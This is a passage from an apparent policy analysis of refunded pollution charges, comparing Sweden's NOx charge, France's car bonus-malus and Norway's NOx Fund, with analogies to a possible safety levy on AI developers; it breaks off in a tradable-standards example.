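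Suppose a plant producing 100 GWh finds a way to adjust boilers that would let the other plants cut their emissions by 1,000 tonnes. Based on 2024 figures, sharing the method would shrink the pot by 50 million kronor and the plant's own refund by about 77,000 kronor a year. Royalties could make up for this loss if the plant held a patent, but know-how about adjusting boilers is hard to patent, and such adjustments produced many of Sweden's cheap early reductions. We cannot tell from the model whether Swedish plants actually kept such methods to themselves.

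Outside suppliers of equipment do not have this problem, since they receive no refund. In the model, a plant will pay them about as much for a new device as it would under a plain tax, as long as there are many small plants that do not cooperate. But if all the plants negotiated as one group, a device that worked equally well for everyone would leave each plant's net payment unchanged, so they would have no more reason to buy it than if there were no charge.

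The drawback could be more serious for AI. A fully refunded levy would give a developer a financial reason to keep a new safety method secret, even though the public would benefit most if every developer used it.

### Why progress stopped, and the proposal to cut the refund

Emissions per MWh fell from 0.248 kilograms in 2000 to 0.175 in 2014 and have barely changed since, with a low of 0.167 in 2020. Meanwhile, EU law requires Sweden to cut its total nitrogen oxide emissions by 66% between 2005 and 2030.

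Naturvårdsverket's *Förslag till förändrad NOx-avgift*, a proposal to change the charge, partly blames the refund. The agency sees it as a subsidy for burning fuel, which weakens the incentive to reduce emissions. It proposes returning only 60% of the money and leaving the rest with the treasury. A smaller refund would also make the charge more like a plain tax, which could ease a later switch to one.

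With this smaller refund, each of the two plants above would receive about 517,000 kronor instead of 861,000. The cleaner plant would gain a net 17,000 kronor or so, and the dirtier one would pay a net 983,000 or so. The difference between them would still be 1 million kronor, so the dirtier plant would save no more by cleaning up than it does now. But producing energy by burning fuel would cost both plants about 3.4 kronor more per MWh.

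The agency's criticism therefore holds for how much energy plants produce, but is weaker for how cleanly they produce it. A smaller refund could still lead to cleaner boilers if managers are more likely to notice a larger bill, which is plausible given how many savings the paper mills missed in the 1990s. But the stagnation may also have other causes. The cheapest reductions were made long ago, and inflation lowers the real value of the charge each year because the rate has been fixed at 50 kronor since 2008.

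Raising the rate would increase the reward for each kilogram avoided. The agency considered this but postponed it, because a higher rate with full refunds would also widen the gap between winners and losers. At 60 kronor instead of 50, the dirtier plant's payment and the cleaner plant's gain would each grow by about a fifth. The agency feared that the wider gap would make it harder to bring new polluters into the scheme, the reform it considered most important.

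These polluters were mainly pulp mills' recovery boilers, which burn the liquid left over from pulping wood to recover chemicals and produce steam. *Yttrande över Naturvårdsverkets rapport Förslag till förändrad NOx-avgift*, a review of the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency's proposal by Regelrådet, Sweden's regulatory review council, gives two reasons for exempting them in 1992: few measured nitrogen oxides continuously, and it was unclear how to count their useful energy. Almost all of them now have the measurements, and the agency's proposed method counts the energy in both the steam and the recovered chemicals. Part of the calculation for liquor boilers, a similar type, still lacks a method. Finding a common measure of output took a long time even though the scheme compares boilers only with one another.

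About 30 of these boilers emit almost 9,000 tonnes a year, so including them would increase the emissions subject to the charge by more than 75%. The agency proposed a separate pool for their first five years, in which they would pay refunds only to each other while they adapted. It estimated their average emissions at 0.20 kilograms per MWh, slightly above the current group's average, so they would probably lose money once the pools merged. The agency based this estimate on 11 boilers and had complete data for only three.

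The agency expected the two changes to cut emissions by between 2,200 and 4,400 tonnes a year, while the government's plan required a cut of 5,600 tonnes from industry and energy by 2030. Companies would pay about 389 million kronor more a year, including 207 million from plants already in the scheme.

### Who wants to keep the refund

The industries' replies to the proposal support the political argument better than the comparison with France does. According to Naturvårdsverket's summary, Energiföretagen, the energy companies' association, opposed a smaller refund and suggested raising the rate and including more polluters instead. A higher rate would raise the price of its members' own pollution, but with full refunds it would also pay them more, because power and heating companies gain more from the scheme than any other industry.

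The forest industry pays the most, and its association, Skogsindustrierna, rejected the proposal completely. It argued that permits already regulate the mills' emissions, that the agency overestimated what the mills could still do to cut them, and that one method of cleaning recovery boilers was unsafe. It also wanted a separate pool for each industry, so that money would not flow from paper mills to power plants. If the refund had to shrink, it wanted either a much lower charge or a fund for environmental investments. Skogsindustrierna and Energiföretagen Sverige told the climate minister in a joint letter, *Låt kväveoxidavgiften vara oförändrad* (2023), that the change would bring considerable costs and no noticeable benefit for the environment or health.

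These positions suggest that refunds create support for a high rate among companies that expect to receive money, but not among those that expect to pay. *Vad som styr mot minskade utsläpp av kväveoxider*, a memo by the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise (Svenskt Näringsliv), goes further and calls for abolishing the charge, arguing that neither the charge nor a tax influences industry's emissions today. This claim fits the recent stagnation better than the 40% fall in the first three years.

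Both associations also objected to describing the refund as a subsidy. But EU state aid rules treat it as existing aid, because Sweden introduced the charge before joining the EU, so even reducing the refund may require Sweden to notify the European Commission.

An official inquiry in 2017, *Brännheta skatter*, had already examined replacing the charge with a plain tax. The agency thought the tax had many advantages, including that polluters would pay for all their emissions, but judged that acceptance of a direct switch was low. The inquiry did not recommend the tax either. Erik Thornström, an energy industry expert who opposed the tax, notes in a separate statement, *Särskilt yttrande av experten Erik Thornström*, that the inquiry left the decision to politicians because it meant weighing the effect on emissions against who would bear the cost.

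The government announced in its autumn 2024 budget bill that recovery boilers and liquor boilers would join the scheme. In May 2025, Skogsindustrierna's *Yttrande över Förslag till ändrade föreskrifter om mätutrustning för bestämmande av miljöavgift* (2025) still described this as a possible change. Naturvårdsverket's September 2025 report repeats the announcement but mentions no decision to reduce the refund.

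## The case for fees without rebates: France's bonus-malus on new cars

In July 2025, France ended the rebates (the *bonus*) in its feebate on new cars, which had run since 2008, but kept the fees (the *malus*). Unlike in Sweden, the state covered any shortfall between fees and rebates. The most detailed recent study of the scheme finds that the fee was worthwhile but the rebate was not, mainly because most people who received the rebate would have bought an electric car without it.

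### How the scheme changed

The government announced the scheme in late 2007, so carmakers had time to change their prices before it began but not their cars. Durrmeyer (2021), in *Winners and Losers*, gives the amounts for the first year:

| Carbon dioxide (grams per km) | Buyer receives or pays |
| --- | --- |
| 61–100 | receives 1,000 euros |
| 101–120 | receives 700 euros |
| 121–130 | receives 200 euros |
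| 131–160 | 0 |
| 161–165 | pays 200 euros |
| 166–200 | pays 750 euros |
| 201–250 | pays 1,600 euros |
| over 250 | pays 2,600 euros |

The rebate for an electric car could reach 5,000 euros. The 1,000-euro rebate was about 8% of the price of the cars that qualified for it, and the highest fee was about 5% of the price of the cars it applied to.

Conte, Dutronc-Postel and colleagues trace the later changes in *Le bonus-malus écologique*, a June 2026 study for the Institut des politiques publiques, a French research institute. The government tightened the fee almost every year, and the maximum reached 70,000 euros in 2025. The fee on a car rated at 150 grams of CO2 per kilometre rose from zero in 2008 to 3,119 euros in 2025, although the emissions test changed in between. Since 2022 France has charged a separate fee on heavy cars.

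Meanwhile, the rebate narrowed to electric cars. It rose to as much as 7,000 euros in 2020. From December 2023 it excluded cars whose production emitted too much carbon dioxide, which in practice meant cars made in Asia, and a year later it shrank for richer households. The Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Décret no 2025-606 du 30 juin 2025 relatif aux aides à l'achat* (2025) ended it for cars ordered from 1 July 2025. Buyers can now get grants through energy savings certificates, a programme that obliges energy suppliers to fund energy savings. These grants cost the state budget nothing and vary by supplier.

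### Three estimates for 2008

In an early study of the scheme, D'Haultfœuille, Givord and Boutin (2014) compared car sales in 2007 and 2008, adjusting for other differences between the two years, and estimated how far people would drive the cars they bought. They found that the scheme cut new cars' average emissions per kilometre by about 4%, but that it also raised sales by 13%, and that people drove more because the more efficient cars were cheaper to run. In an OECD paper, *Are environmental tax policies beneficial?*, Teusch and Braathen (2019) report a net increase of 169,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide per quarter.

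Durrmeyer instead built a model of the whole car market. She matched new-car registrations from 2003 to 2008 with the income and household size of each municipality, and estimated how much different buyers cared about price, fuel costs and size. She also modelled how carmakers set prices, then simulated 2008 without the scheme. In her results, the scheme raised sales by only 1.9% and cut average emissions by 1.6%. Buyers gained 172 million euros and carmakers 157 million, while the state lost 212 million. After small adjustments for pollution, the net gain to society was between 116 and 119 million euros.

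Teusch and Braathen started from the 2014 study but followed the cars sold in 2008 over an assumed life of 15 years. They found that the scheme saved 4.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, worth 212 million euros. But the extra driving caused congestion, accidents and local air pollution, whose costs were ten times the climate benefit.

| | D'Haultfœuille and colleagues | Durrmeyer | Teusch and Braathen |
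| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Period for emissions | one quarter | one year | 15 years |
| Extra car sales | 13% | 1.9% | 13% |
| Change in carbon dioxide (tonnes) | +169,000 | −39,000 to +12,000 | −4.8 million |
| Overall balance (euros) | not estimated | +116 to +119 million | −3.3 billion |

Part of the disagreement comes from the period over which emissions are counted. The 2014 study assumes that making a car emits 5.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne the car weighs. Making a 1.2-tonne car therefore emits 6.6 tonnes, as much as driving it about 48,000 kilometres at the average rate for new cars in 2008. The emissions from building the extra cars exceed the savings on the road in a single quarter, but the savings are larger over 15 years. The longer period is better for judging the climate effect because the cars stay on the road for years.

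The number of extra cars matters more for the overall balance. The 2014 study attributes to the scheme all of the change in sales that its adjustments could not explain, including any effect of publicity or of a growing taste for low-emission cars. Durrmeyer counts only the effect of prices. She puts the state's net subsidy at about 170 euros per car, roughly 1% of a typical price, so prices alone seem unlikely to have raised sales by 13%. If the true increase was closer to 2%, the scheme caused much less extra driving than Teusch and Braathen assume, and their estimated loss of 3.3 billion euros is far too high. They also combine the 13% increase with buyers' and carmakers' gains from an earlier version of Durrmeyer's study. They warn that their result is very uncertain, ranging from a loss of 6.2 billion euros to a gain of about 100 million, and that it covers only the first year.

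Durrmeyer's positive balance depends on higher profits for carmakers, which came almost entirely from selling more cars. Without those profits the scheme would not come out ahead, because buyers gained about 40 million euros less than the state lost. Peugeot-Citroën and Renault gained most, while Porsche lost about a third of its French profits. Her estimates for carbon dioxide range from a fall of 39,000 tonnes a year, if every extra buyer replaced an old car, to a rise of 12,000 tonnes, if every extra sale put another car on the road.

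The same question would arise if a levy paid an AI developer for safeguards it would have adopted anyway. The payment would not make its models safer, but the developer could use the money to cut prices and attract more users. Total risk would fall if those users came from a less careful developer, and rise if they would not otherwise have used AI for the task. The payment would also increase the developer's profit, which Durrmeyer's method counts as a benefit, though raising profits is not the purpose of a safety levy.

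### The diesel side effect

The scheme rewarded low carbon dioxide emissions without accounting for other exhaust pollutants. Diesel engines burn less fuel per kilometre than petrol engines, so they emit less carbon dioxide, but in 2008 they emitted more nitrogen oxides and fine particles, which damage the lungs. Durrmeyer estimates that the scheme raised diesel's share of new cars from 70.5% to 71%. As a result, the average new car emitted 0.5% more nitrogen oxides and 0.3% more particles. The increase in nitrogen oxides was largest where the air already contained the most nitrogen dioxide.

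The harm from all local pollutants was small, at most 1.3 million euros a year. Teusch and Braathen's much larger figure comes from extra driving, because they assume the new cars polluted as much per kilometre as the rest of the fleet. Durrmeyer also simulated schemes that penalised diesel but had the same cost and effect on carbon dioxide. These limited the rise in nitrogen oxides and particles but led to more carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel, so no version reduced every pollutant.

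A safety levy could have a similar side effect if it measured only some of the risks. For example, a levy that rewarded developers for preventing misuse might encourage them to restrict access to their models, which would make it harder for outside researchers to find other faults. A developer that had already planned to restrict access would collect the rebate without creating any new side effect, but the rebate would also give it a reason to restrict access further.

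### Who would have bought an electric car anyway?

By 2022, the rebate for an electric car was about 6,000 euros, and the main question was how many buyers needed it. Conte and colleagues answer this with a model of how households choose cars. They matched new-car registrations from 2022 and 2023 with tax and family records covering nearly 30 million households. In the model, each household either buys one of about 700 types of new car or buys no new car, which means keeping its old one or buying a used one. The choice depends on engine type, body style, running cost and the price after any fee or rebate.

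To predict what people would do without the rebate, the researchers needed to know how strongly they respond to price. Expensive cars are usually better, so simply comparing them with cheap ones would be misleading. The researchers instead used the fact that poorer households received a larger rebate, which meant two households could face different prices for the same car. They also surveyed new-car buyers about what they would have chosen if their preferred car had not been available.

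They then set the rebate to zero, left everything else unchanged, and calculated what each household would have bought. They did the same for the fee.

| Households' new cars in 2022 | Actual scheme | Change without the rebate | Change without the fee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All buyers | 490,000 | −9,000 | +2,000 |
| Electric cars | 93,400 | −17,700 | −400 |
| Lifetime carbon dioxide (kilotonnes) | 7,236 | +164 | +63 |

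Without the rebate, 75,700 of the 93,400 buyers, or about 81%, would still have chosen an electric car. This windfall share was about two-thirds among some of the poorer households and 99% among the richest 3%, who buy many of the new cars. The state paid out 502 million euros in rebates for 17,700 additional electric cars, or about 28,000 euros for each.

The term slightly favours critics of the rebate, because it covers everyone who would have bought some electric car anyway, including buyers for whom the rebate may have changed which one they chose. Malgouyres, Mayer and Nolden (2025), in *The Trade-Off Between Decarbonization and Reshoring*, found that this effect can be large. They compared electric models that lost the rebate in 2024 because of their production emissions with models that kept it. Sales of the excluded models fell by about 60% relative to the others, but electric cars'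 share of the market fell by only 0.9 percentage points, apparently because many buyers switched to another electric car.

Now suppose a levy scheme offers ten AI developers a rebate of 50 million euros each for protecting their models against theft, and eight of them would have done so anyway. The scheme pays out 500 million euros and gains two protected models, at 250 million each. A fee of 50 million on every unprotected model would give the other two developers the same incentive without paying the eight anything. This is the main argument for a fee without a rebate. The French evidence on which cars people chose suggests, however, that a rebate based on the quality of protection could still persuade the eight to choose a better kind.

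### Was the rebate a waste of money?

Conte and colleagues add up the gains and losses to buyers, the state and the climate. They value each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided at 300 euros, the official French figure.

| Million euros in 2022 | Fee | Rebate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buyers | −19 | +63 |
| Fees collected or rebates paid | +101 | −502 |
| Lost taxes on fuel and electricity | −25 | −58 |
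| Carbon dioxide avoided | +19 | +49 |
| Net effect on welfare | +76 | −448 |

The fee produced a net gain of 76 million euros and the rebate a net loss of 448 million. At 1,000 euros per tonne, the fee would gain 120 million and the rebate would still lose 333 million.

However, the figures for buyers are hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. Conte and colleagues explain that a windfall recipient gains the full value of the rebate, because the same car becomes cheaper. If 81% of the 502 million euros went to such people, they gained about 400 million, but the table shows a gain of only 63 million for all buyers. In Malgouyres and colleagues' study of the excluded models, the two figures were much closer, with buyers losing 214 million euros and the state saving 237 million.

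If windfall recipients gained the full amount, the rebate's loss in 2022 was between 10 and 100 million euros. The fee has the reverse problem, because buyers paid 101 million euros in fees and can hardly have lost only 19 million. With the larger loss, the fee's gain disappears. The fee still ranks above the rebate, but the gap between them is much smaller.

A rebate paid to someone who would have bought the car anyway only moves money from taxpayers to car buyers. This may be unfair, especially when the buyers are rich, but it is a loss to society as a whole only if raising the money does damage, for example by discouraging work. Economists disagree about how large this damage is. Teusch and Braathen use an estimate that it costs society 1.42 euros to raise one euro from green taxes in France. At that rate, raising the 560 million euros that the rebate cost the state did another 235 million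 euros of damage, and the rebate was clearly a poor use of money. The fee would show a small gain again, because it brought money in.

The same reasoning applies to developers who receive a rebate for safeguards they already have. In a levy that funds itself, other developers' fees pay for the rebate, so taxpayers lose nothing directly. But the government can't then use those fees for something else, such as independent safety research or lower taxes. The cost of the windfall therefore depends on the best alternative use of the money.

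The French result depends on several other assumptions. The model excludes company cars and holds carmakers' prices the same with and without the rebate. Without the rebate, carmakers might have cut the prices of electric cars to keep customers, in which case even fewer sales depended on it. The carbon dioxide estimate covers only new cars, so it omits the old petrol cars that some buyers would otherwise have kept. About half of the extra electric cars went to people who would not otherwise have bought a new car. Counting their old cars might double the rebate's saving of 164 kilotonnes, but at 300 euros per tonne the extra saving would be worth only about 50 million euros.

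### The defence of the rebate

Even in this unfavourable study, the rebate avoided 164 kilotonnes of carbon dioxide and the fee only 63. Conte and colleagues say that the rebate did much more than the fee to make new cars cleaner, but at a much higher cost. The study compares a large rebate with a small fee. Half of the buyers who paid a fee in 2022 paid no more than about 240 euros, a small fraction of the rebate for an electric car.

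A higher fee would have done more. France Stratégie (2024), a government think tank, reports that an extra 1,000 euros on the fee was associated with about 11% fewer sales of the cars subject to it. But the fee and the rebate also changed different choices. The fee led buyers of petrol and diesel cars to choose slightly cleaner ones, but it led hardly anyone to choose an electric car. If this pattern held for AI, a modest fee might lead developers to improve their existing safeguards, while an expensive new safeguard would require a much larger incentive. That incentive could still be a fee if companies could afford it.

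Earlier research also put the benefits higher. France Stratégie estimated that the scheme cut the average emissions of new cars by 12% in 2021, while Conte and colleagues' figure for 2022 is closer to 5%. Montout and Robinet (2024), in *Le soutien au développement des véhicules électriques est-il adapté ?*, put the cost at 600 to 800 euros per tonne. Conte and colleagues found that the rebate cost the state about 3,400 euros per tonne, including lost fuel taxes. The rebate varied too little between 2015 and 2021 for France Stratégie to measure its effect separately, so the 12% estimate assumes that a euro of rebate changes behaviour as much as a euro of fee, which France Stratégie calls a strong assumption. The newer study is more convincing on this point because it uses real differences in the rebate.

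These estimates leave out any effect the rebate had on the supply of electric cars. Electric cars' share of new cars rose from 2% in 2019 to 17% in 2023, and carmakers may have developed more models because they expected subsidised customers. Even payments to people who would have bought an electric car anyway could encourage this, since a carmaker planning a new model cares about the size of the market, whatever each customer's reason for buying. Similarly, a rebate for AI safeguards could attract companies that develop monitoring or security tools, even if most AI developers buying those tools would have bought something similar anyway.

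Sales since July 2025 do not settle whether fees work without rebates, because buyers still received certificate grants in place of the rebate. CCFA's *Immatriculations mensuelles par energie Juin 2026* (2026), the French carmakers' monthly figures, shows that registrations of electric cars rose by 63% in the first half of 2026 and reached 28% of the market. The Connexion's *Electric car sales rise sharply in 2026* (2026) reports that carmakers also credited a sharp rise in petrol and diesel prices.

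Better targeting can reduce windfalls without ending the rebate. Official figures in SDES's *En 2024, 67 % des aides de l'État à l'acquisition d'une voiture* show that lower-income households received two-thirds of state aid for electric cars in 2024, and Conte and colleagues found that these households respond more to price. But even a well-targeted rebate would not apply to most sales, because richer households buy most new cars. An AI levy could have the same problem. Small developers with little money for safety might respond most to a rebate, while the largest developers, whose models may pose the greatest risk, might already have paid for the safeguards that qualify for it.

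The remaining defence of rebates is that they make people more willing to accept the fee. Durrmeyer points to the yellow vest protests of 2018, which began over a higher tax on diesel fuel and shook the government, as evidence of what can happen when a green tax hits people who depend on their cars. The bonus-malus paid rebates as well as charging fees, and its maximum fee rose from 2,600 euros to many times that. Nobody knows whether France could have introduced the fee alone. But it has kept the fee since ending the state rebate, and the law provides for a maximum of 90,000 euros in 2027. The highest fees fall mostly on wealthy buyers, however, which may explain why they provoke less anger than a fuel tax.

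Paying AI developers for safeguards they already have may be reasonable if the rebate is meant to win their consent to the levy. Like Sweden's energy companies, they would have a reason to defend it. Such a rebate should be judged by how high a fee it makes politically possible. France's experience suggests that a government could later withdraw the rebate and keep the fee, although a few large AI companies could resist this more effectively than millions of car buyers.

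## The case for an industry-run fund: Norway's NOx Fund

Norway also taxes nitrogen oxides (NOx), but nearly all the taxable emissions come from companies that pay a smaller amount into the NOx Fund instead. The companies' own business organisations run the fund, which spends the money on reducing its members' emissions. In return, the members must keep their combined emissions under a cap. This is a spending-based refund, unlike Sweden's output-based one.

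### How the tax, the agreement and the fund fit together

Norway introduced the tax in 2007 to meet its international commitments on nitrogen oxides. The rate for 2026 is 26.94 kroner per kilogram. According to *NOx tax*, a guide from the tax authority Skatteetaten, the tax covers ships and other craft with more than 750 kilowatts of engine power, large boilers and turbines, and flares at oil and gas facilities. It doesn't cover cars and lorries because their engines are smaller.

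A company can avoid the tax by joining an agreement between the state and 15 business organisations. Klima- og miljødepartementet's *Tillegg for perioden 2026-2027 til Miljøavtale om reduksjon av NOX-utslipp* (2022), which extended the agreement to 2027, lists associations for fishing boats, airlines, shipowners, manufacturers and oil companies, among others. Under NOx-fondet's *Tilslutningserklæring til NOx-avtalen 2018-2025* (2017), the declaration companies sign, members pay the fund for each kilogram of NOx they emit, draw up a plan of possible reductions and carry out measures. At the end of 2024 the agreement had 944 members.

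The fund collects about 1 billion kroner a year and awards a similar amount in grants, according to the finance ministry's consultation paper *Avvikle eller videreføre avgift på NOX* (2026). The ministry estimates that the exemption cost the state 1.71 billion kroner in lost tax in 2025. The tax itself should raise only about 45 million kroner in 2026.

The fund's board sets the contribution per kilogram. The total depends on how much support companies need to stay under the cap, according to *Prolongation of the temporary NOx tax exemption* (2024), a decision by the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which enforces state aid rules in Norway. The 1 billion kroner averages roughly 12 to 15 kroner per kilogram, about half the tax rate. Oil and gas companies pay a higher rate than other members. NOx-fondet's *Årsrapport 2019* explains that the fund raised its rates considerably after 2017 because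 members had already made many of the cheap reductions and the new agreement required larger ones.

The grants cover part of the cost of a measure. NOx-fondet (2020) offered 200 kroner per kilogram cut for some measures. For a ship that replaces an older one, NOx-fondet's *Veiledning støtteprogram for flåtefornyelse* (2021) limited the grant to 10% of the new ship's price. From 2018 to 2024 the fund paid 4.97 billion kroner for 441 completed measures, which it estimates cut yearly emissions by about 17,400 tonnes. That is 285 kroner per kilogram of yearly reduction. If a measure lasts ten years, the grant is about 28 kroner per kilogram avoided, excluding the company's own spending, which is slightly more than the tax rate.

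Industries do not receive grants in proportion to what they pay into the fund. Oil and gas accounts for about half of the lost tax, and so for about half of members' taxable emissions, but it received only 21% of the grants, while shipping received 54%. Oil companies still pay less than they would under the full tax, which may explain why they object less to this transfer than Sweden's paper mills do to theirs.

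### The collective cap

The cap fell from 202,510 tonnes for 2018 and 2019 together to 161,000 tonnes for 2026 and 2027. If members exceed it, they all owe part of the tax on all their emissions for both years:

penalty per kilogram = 15 × percentage above the cap × tax rate

| Emissions above the cap | Share of the tax owed | Penalty per kg at the 2026 rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 15% | 4.04 kroner |
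| 4% | 60% | 16.16 kroner |
| 6.7% or more | 100% | 26.94 kroner |

In earlier periods members owed nothing until they were more than 3% over the cap. For 2026 and 2027 any excess triggers the penalty.

If the members exceeded the cap by 4%, they would together owe about 2.7 billion kroner. One more tonne of emissions would raise their combined bill by about 436,000 kroner, because it would increase the rate that everyone pays. If a company that emitted 200 tonnes over the two years were responsible for that extra tonne, it would pay only about 17,000 kroner of the increase. The cap alone therefore gives a small company little reason to cut emissions. The fund gives it more reason by charging for each kilogram it emits and helping to pay for its reductions.

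The current cap may not require much. The main sectors in the scheme emitted about 78,000 tonnes in 2024, including some from small sources outside it, which is below the cap's average of 80,500 tonnes a year. This comparison is rough because the national statistics omit parts of domestic voyages outside Norwegian waters, which the tax covers. But the parties agreed the cap in 2022, and a target set several years ahead can become too easy if technology improves faster than expected.

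### How a low fee can have the effect of a high one

A company that pays a fee on its emissions and receives a subsidy for clean-up equipment has two reasons to buy the equipment. If the fee is *t* per kilogram and the fund pays a share *s* of the cost, the company will buy any equipment that costs less than this amount per kilogram avoided:

*t* / (1 − *s*)

With a fee of 15 per kilogram and a subsidy of two-thirds, a company will buy equipment that costs up to 45 per kilogram of emissions avoided. It would buy the same equipment under a plain tax of 45, but would then pay three times as much for each kilogram it still emits.

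The economists Hagem, Holtsmark and Sterner have analysed this kind of refund, which distorts the choice between ways of reducing emissions because it subsidises only some of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ship emits 100,000 kilograms a year. Exhaust cleaning would cut 60,000 kilograms at 40 kroner per kilogram, and sailing more slowly would cut 10,000 at 20 kroner per kilogram in lost income.

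| | Tax of 45 | Fee of 15 and two-thirds subsidy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remaining emissions | 30,000 kg | 40,000 kg |
| Tax or fee | 1.35 million | 0.6 million |
| Company's share of exhaust cleaning | 2.4 million | 0.8 million |
| Income lost by sailing slowly | 0.2 million | 0 |
| Total cost to the company | 3.95 million | 1.4 million |

Under the tax, the company installs the exhaust cleaning and slows down. Under the fund, it still installs the exhaust cleaning, which costs it about 13 kroner per kilogram after the subsidy, but it does not slow down, because that would cost 20 kroner per kilogram to save a fee of 15. To replace the lost emission cuts, the fund might have to subsidise equipment costing 44 kroner per kilogram on another ship, more than twice the cost of sailing slowly.

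The fund's income also has to cover its spending. In this example it pays out 1.6 million kroner a year for the ship and receives 0.6 million, so the other 1 million has to come from members that pay without receiving grants. The fund can afford a high subsidy only if few companies need it at once.

Norway's government used a similar argument to defend the exemption. It told the EFTA Surveillance Authority that without the fund, the tax would probably not reduce emissions effectively unless the rate rose substantially, and that many companies could not pass the cost on because they sell at world market prices. The authority accepted that the full tax would raise costs substantially for most of the companies. An evaluation of the exemption by the consultancy Menon, *Evaluering av fritak for betaling av NOx-avgift* (2024), found instead that the full tax would have raised most companies' operating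 costs relatively little, although it would have hurt the profits of some. That finding weakens the case for the exemption, but not the argument that subsidies encourage companies to buy equipment.

### Did the fund reduce emissions?

Norway emitted 120,531 tonnes of nitrogen oxides in 2024, 42.7% less than in 2005. Finansdepartementet also reports each sector's change over the last ten years.

| Sector | Covered by the tax or fund? | Change over ten years |
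| --- | --- | --- |
| Road traffic | No | −58.0% |
| Domestic shipping | Larger ships | −48.1% |
| Oil and gas | Yes | −33.5% |
| Industry and mining | Yes | −25.3% |
| Fishing | Larger boats | −22.2% |
| Domestic aviation | Yes | −8.6% |

The fall in Norway's total NOx emissions is poor evidence for the fund, because emissions fell fastest in road transport, which is outside the scheme. This difference does not mean that the fund failed, since road vehicles have their own emission standards and many Norwegians have switched to electric cars, while a ship or an oil platform can stay in use for decades.

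The taxed companies' emissions fell from about 160,000 tonnes in 2007 to about 90,000 in 2022, which Menon attributes largely to the agreements and the fund. Menon compared actual emissions with an estimate of what they would have been if the companies had continued as in 2007. The gap was largest in the early years and has since narrowed, which suggests that new technology and climate policy would have produced more of the recent reductions anyway.

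The industry's own figure is higher. Offshore Norge (2026), the oil and gas companies' association, credits fund-supported projects with cutting emissions by about 70,000 tonnes a year, which is as large as the whole fall Menon reports. Both figures can be right only if those projects caused all of the decline, or if emissions would otherwise have risen.

Some companies would have made their reductions without a grant, like the French buyers who would have chosen an electric car anyway. The finance ministry points out that a grant does not prove that the project depended on it. The fund tries to screen out such projects. NOx-fondet's *Veiledning støtteprogram for flåtefornyelse* (2020) ruled out grants for a replacement ship if the company had already decided to buy it, or if a breakdown, regulation or tender already required the company to retire the old one. However, a company knows its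 plans better than the fund does, and can apply before it formally decides.

### Whether to end the tax

In April 2026 the finance ministry asked for views on ending the tax in January 2028, after the current agreement expires, or in January 2030. It argued that the tax had probably achieved its purpose. Norway expects to accept an emissions limit of about 99,000 tonnes a year from 2030, and the government's latest projection for that year is 91,200 tonnes. The projection assumes that the tax continues but leaves out climate policies that Norway has not yet adopted, which would also reduce nitrogen oxides.

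Offshore Norge answered that Norway would probably miss the 2030 limit if the tax ended in 2028. It cited an analysis that the fund had commissioned from the consultancy DNV, which estimated that about 20,000 tonnes of yearly reductions would probably be lost. Many ships clean their exhaust by spraying urea into it, and their owners have to keep buying the urea. Without a fee on emissions, these owners could save money by switching the equipment off. Ships that can run on either gas or oil might also go back to oil whenever it was cheaper.

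The fund has an interest in this estimate, but the mechanism is plausible. A grant can pay for equipment, but once it is installed, a company has a reason to cover the running costs only if a fee or rule remains in place. Norway is projected to be only about 8,000 tonnes below its limit in 2030, so it could miss the limit even if DNV's figure were double the true amount. But national emissions have fallen by about 7,000 tonnes a year over the last decade. If that continued, they would reach about 79,000 tonnes in 2030, and losing 20,000 tonnes of reductions would leave Norway almost exactly at the limit.

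The manufacturers' association, Norsk Industri, agrees with the oil companies about the date. In *Høring om avvikling eller videreføring av NOx-avgiften* (2026), it accepts that the tax has largely served its purpose but wants to keep it until 2030 if the agreement continues too. It describes the fund as the only policy that helps manufacturers cut nitrogen oxides and expects the fund to close if the tax ends. Both associations are defending a tax from which their members are almost entirely exempt because the fund depends on it.

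Any proposal to end the tax would come in the state budget and would need parliament's approval.

### What an AI industry fund would need

AI developers could pay into a similar fund and apply to it for help with safeguards. In Norway, the tax gives companies a reason to join the fund and to stay when contributions rise. AI developers would need a similar reason, so a government would first have to pass a tax on AI risk and be ready to collect it.

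The fund could avoid some of the difficulty of measuring risk by basing charges on something simpler, such as revenue or computing power, and relying on grants to improve safety. But adding a safeguard would then not reduce a developer's contributions, so the fund might have to pay almost the whole cost of the safeguard. The developer would also have little reason to keep it working. For example, a grant might pay for a system that detects misuse, but the developer would still have to employ people to investigate its alerts.

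The members would also need a collective target. Since nobody can add up AI risk in tonnes, the target might be a set of measures, such as protecting every member's most capable models against theft to an agreed standard by a set date. If any member failed, all would owe part of the tax. This could encourage developers to share safety methods, because each would benefit when the others met the standard. Sweden's refund, by contrast, can discourage such sharing.

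Someone outside the industry would have to check the results. In Norway, the environment agency judges whether members have met the cap, and the fund hires consultants to assess applications and verify completed measures. The fund has five or six employees and costs about 20 million kroner a year to run, around 2% of what it collects. Verification would probably cost more for AI, because assessors can't calculate a reduction in risk as they can calculate a reduction in NOx from fuel use and engine type. The assessors' independence would also matter more, because the fund's board would come from a handful of rival developers and would award grants to those same companies.

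An AI fund could also distort the choice of measures more than the NOx Fund does for ships. Delaying a release or removing a dangerous ability may be the cheapest way to reduce a model's risk, but the cost is mostly lost sales, which a developer can't document with an invoice. The fund would be more likely to pay for security equipment and monitoring software, even where waiting another three months would reduce the risk more.

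## The case for tradable standards instead of fees and rebates

Norway's fund works only because companies would otherwise owe a tax, whereas a tradable performance standard doesn't need a tax. The government sets a required emission intensity, and firms that beat it earn credits that firms that miss it must buy. The worse performers therefore pay the better ones without the money passing through the treasury.

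The United States used this method in the 1980s to take lead out of petrol. *Price Limits in a Tradable Performance Standard* (Wang, Pizer and Munnings, 2021) describes how refineries had to cut the average lead content of petrol to a tenth of its original level and could trade with each other from 1982. The refineries had met the target at low cost by the time the scheme ended in 1987.

### Two firms and one required intensity

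The two firms that paid a refunded charge in the first example each produce 100 units of output. Suppose the government now requires an intensity of 0.4 instead of charging for emissions.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emissions | 60 | 20 |
| Emissions allowed at 0.4 per unit of output | 40 | 40 |
| Credits | must buy 20 | earns 20 |
| Net result at 10 per credit | pays 200 | receives 200 |

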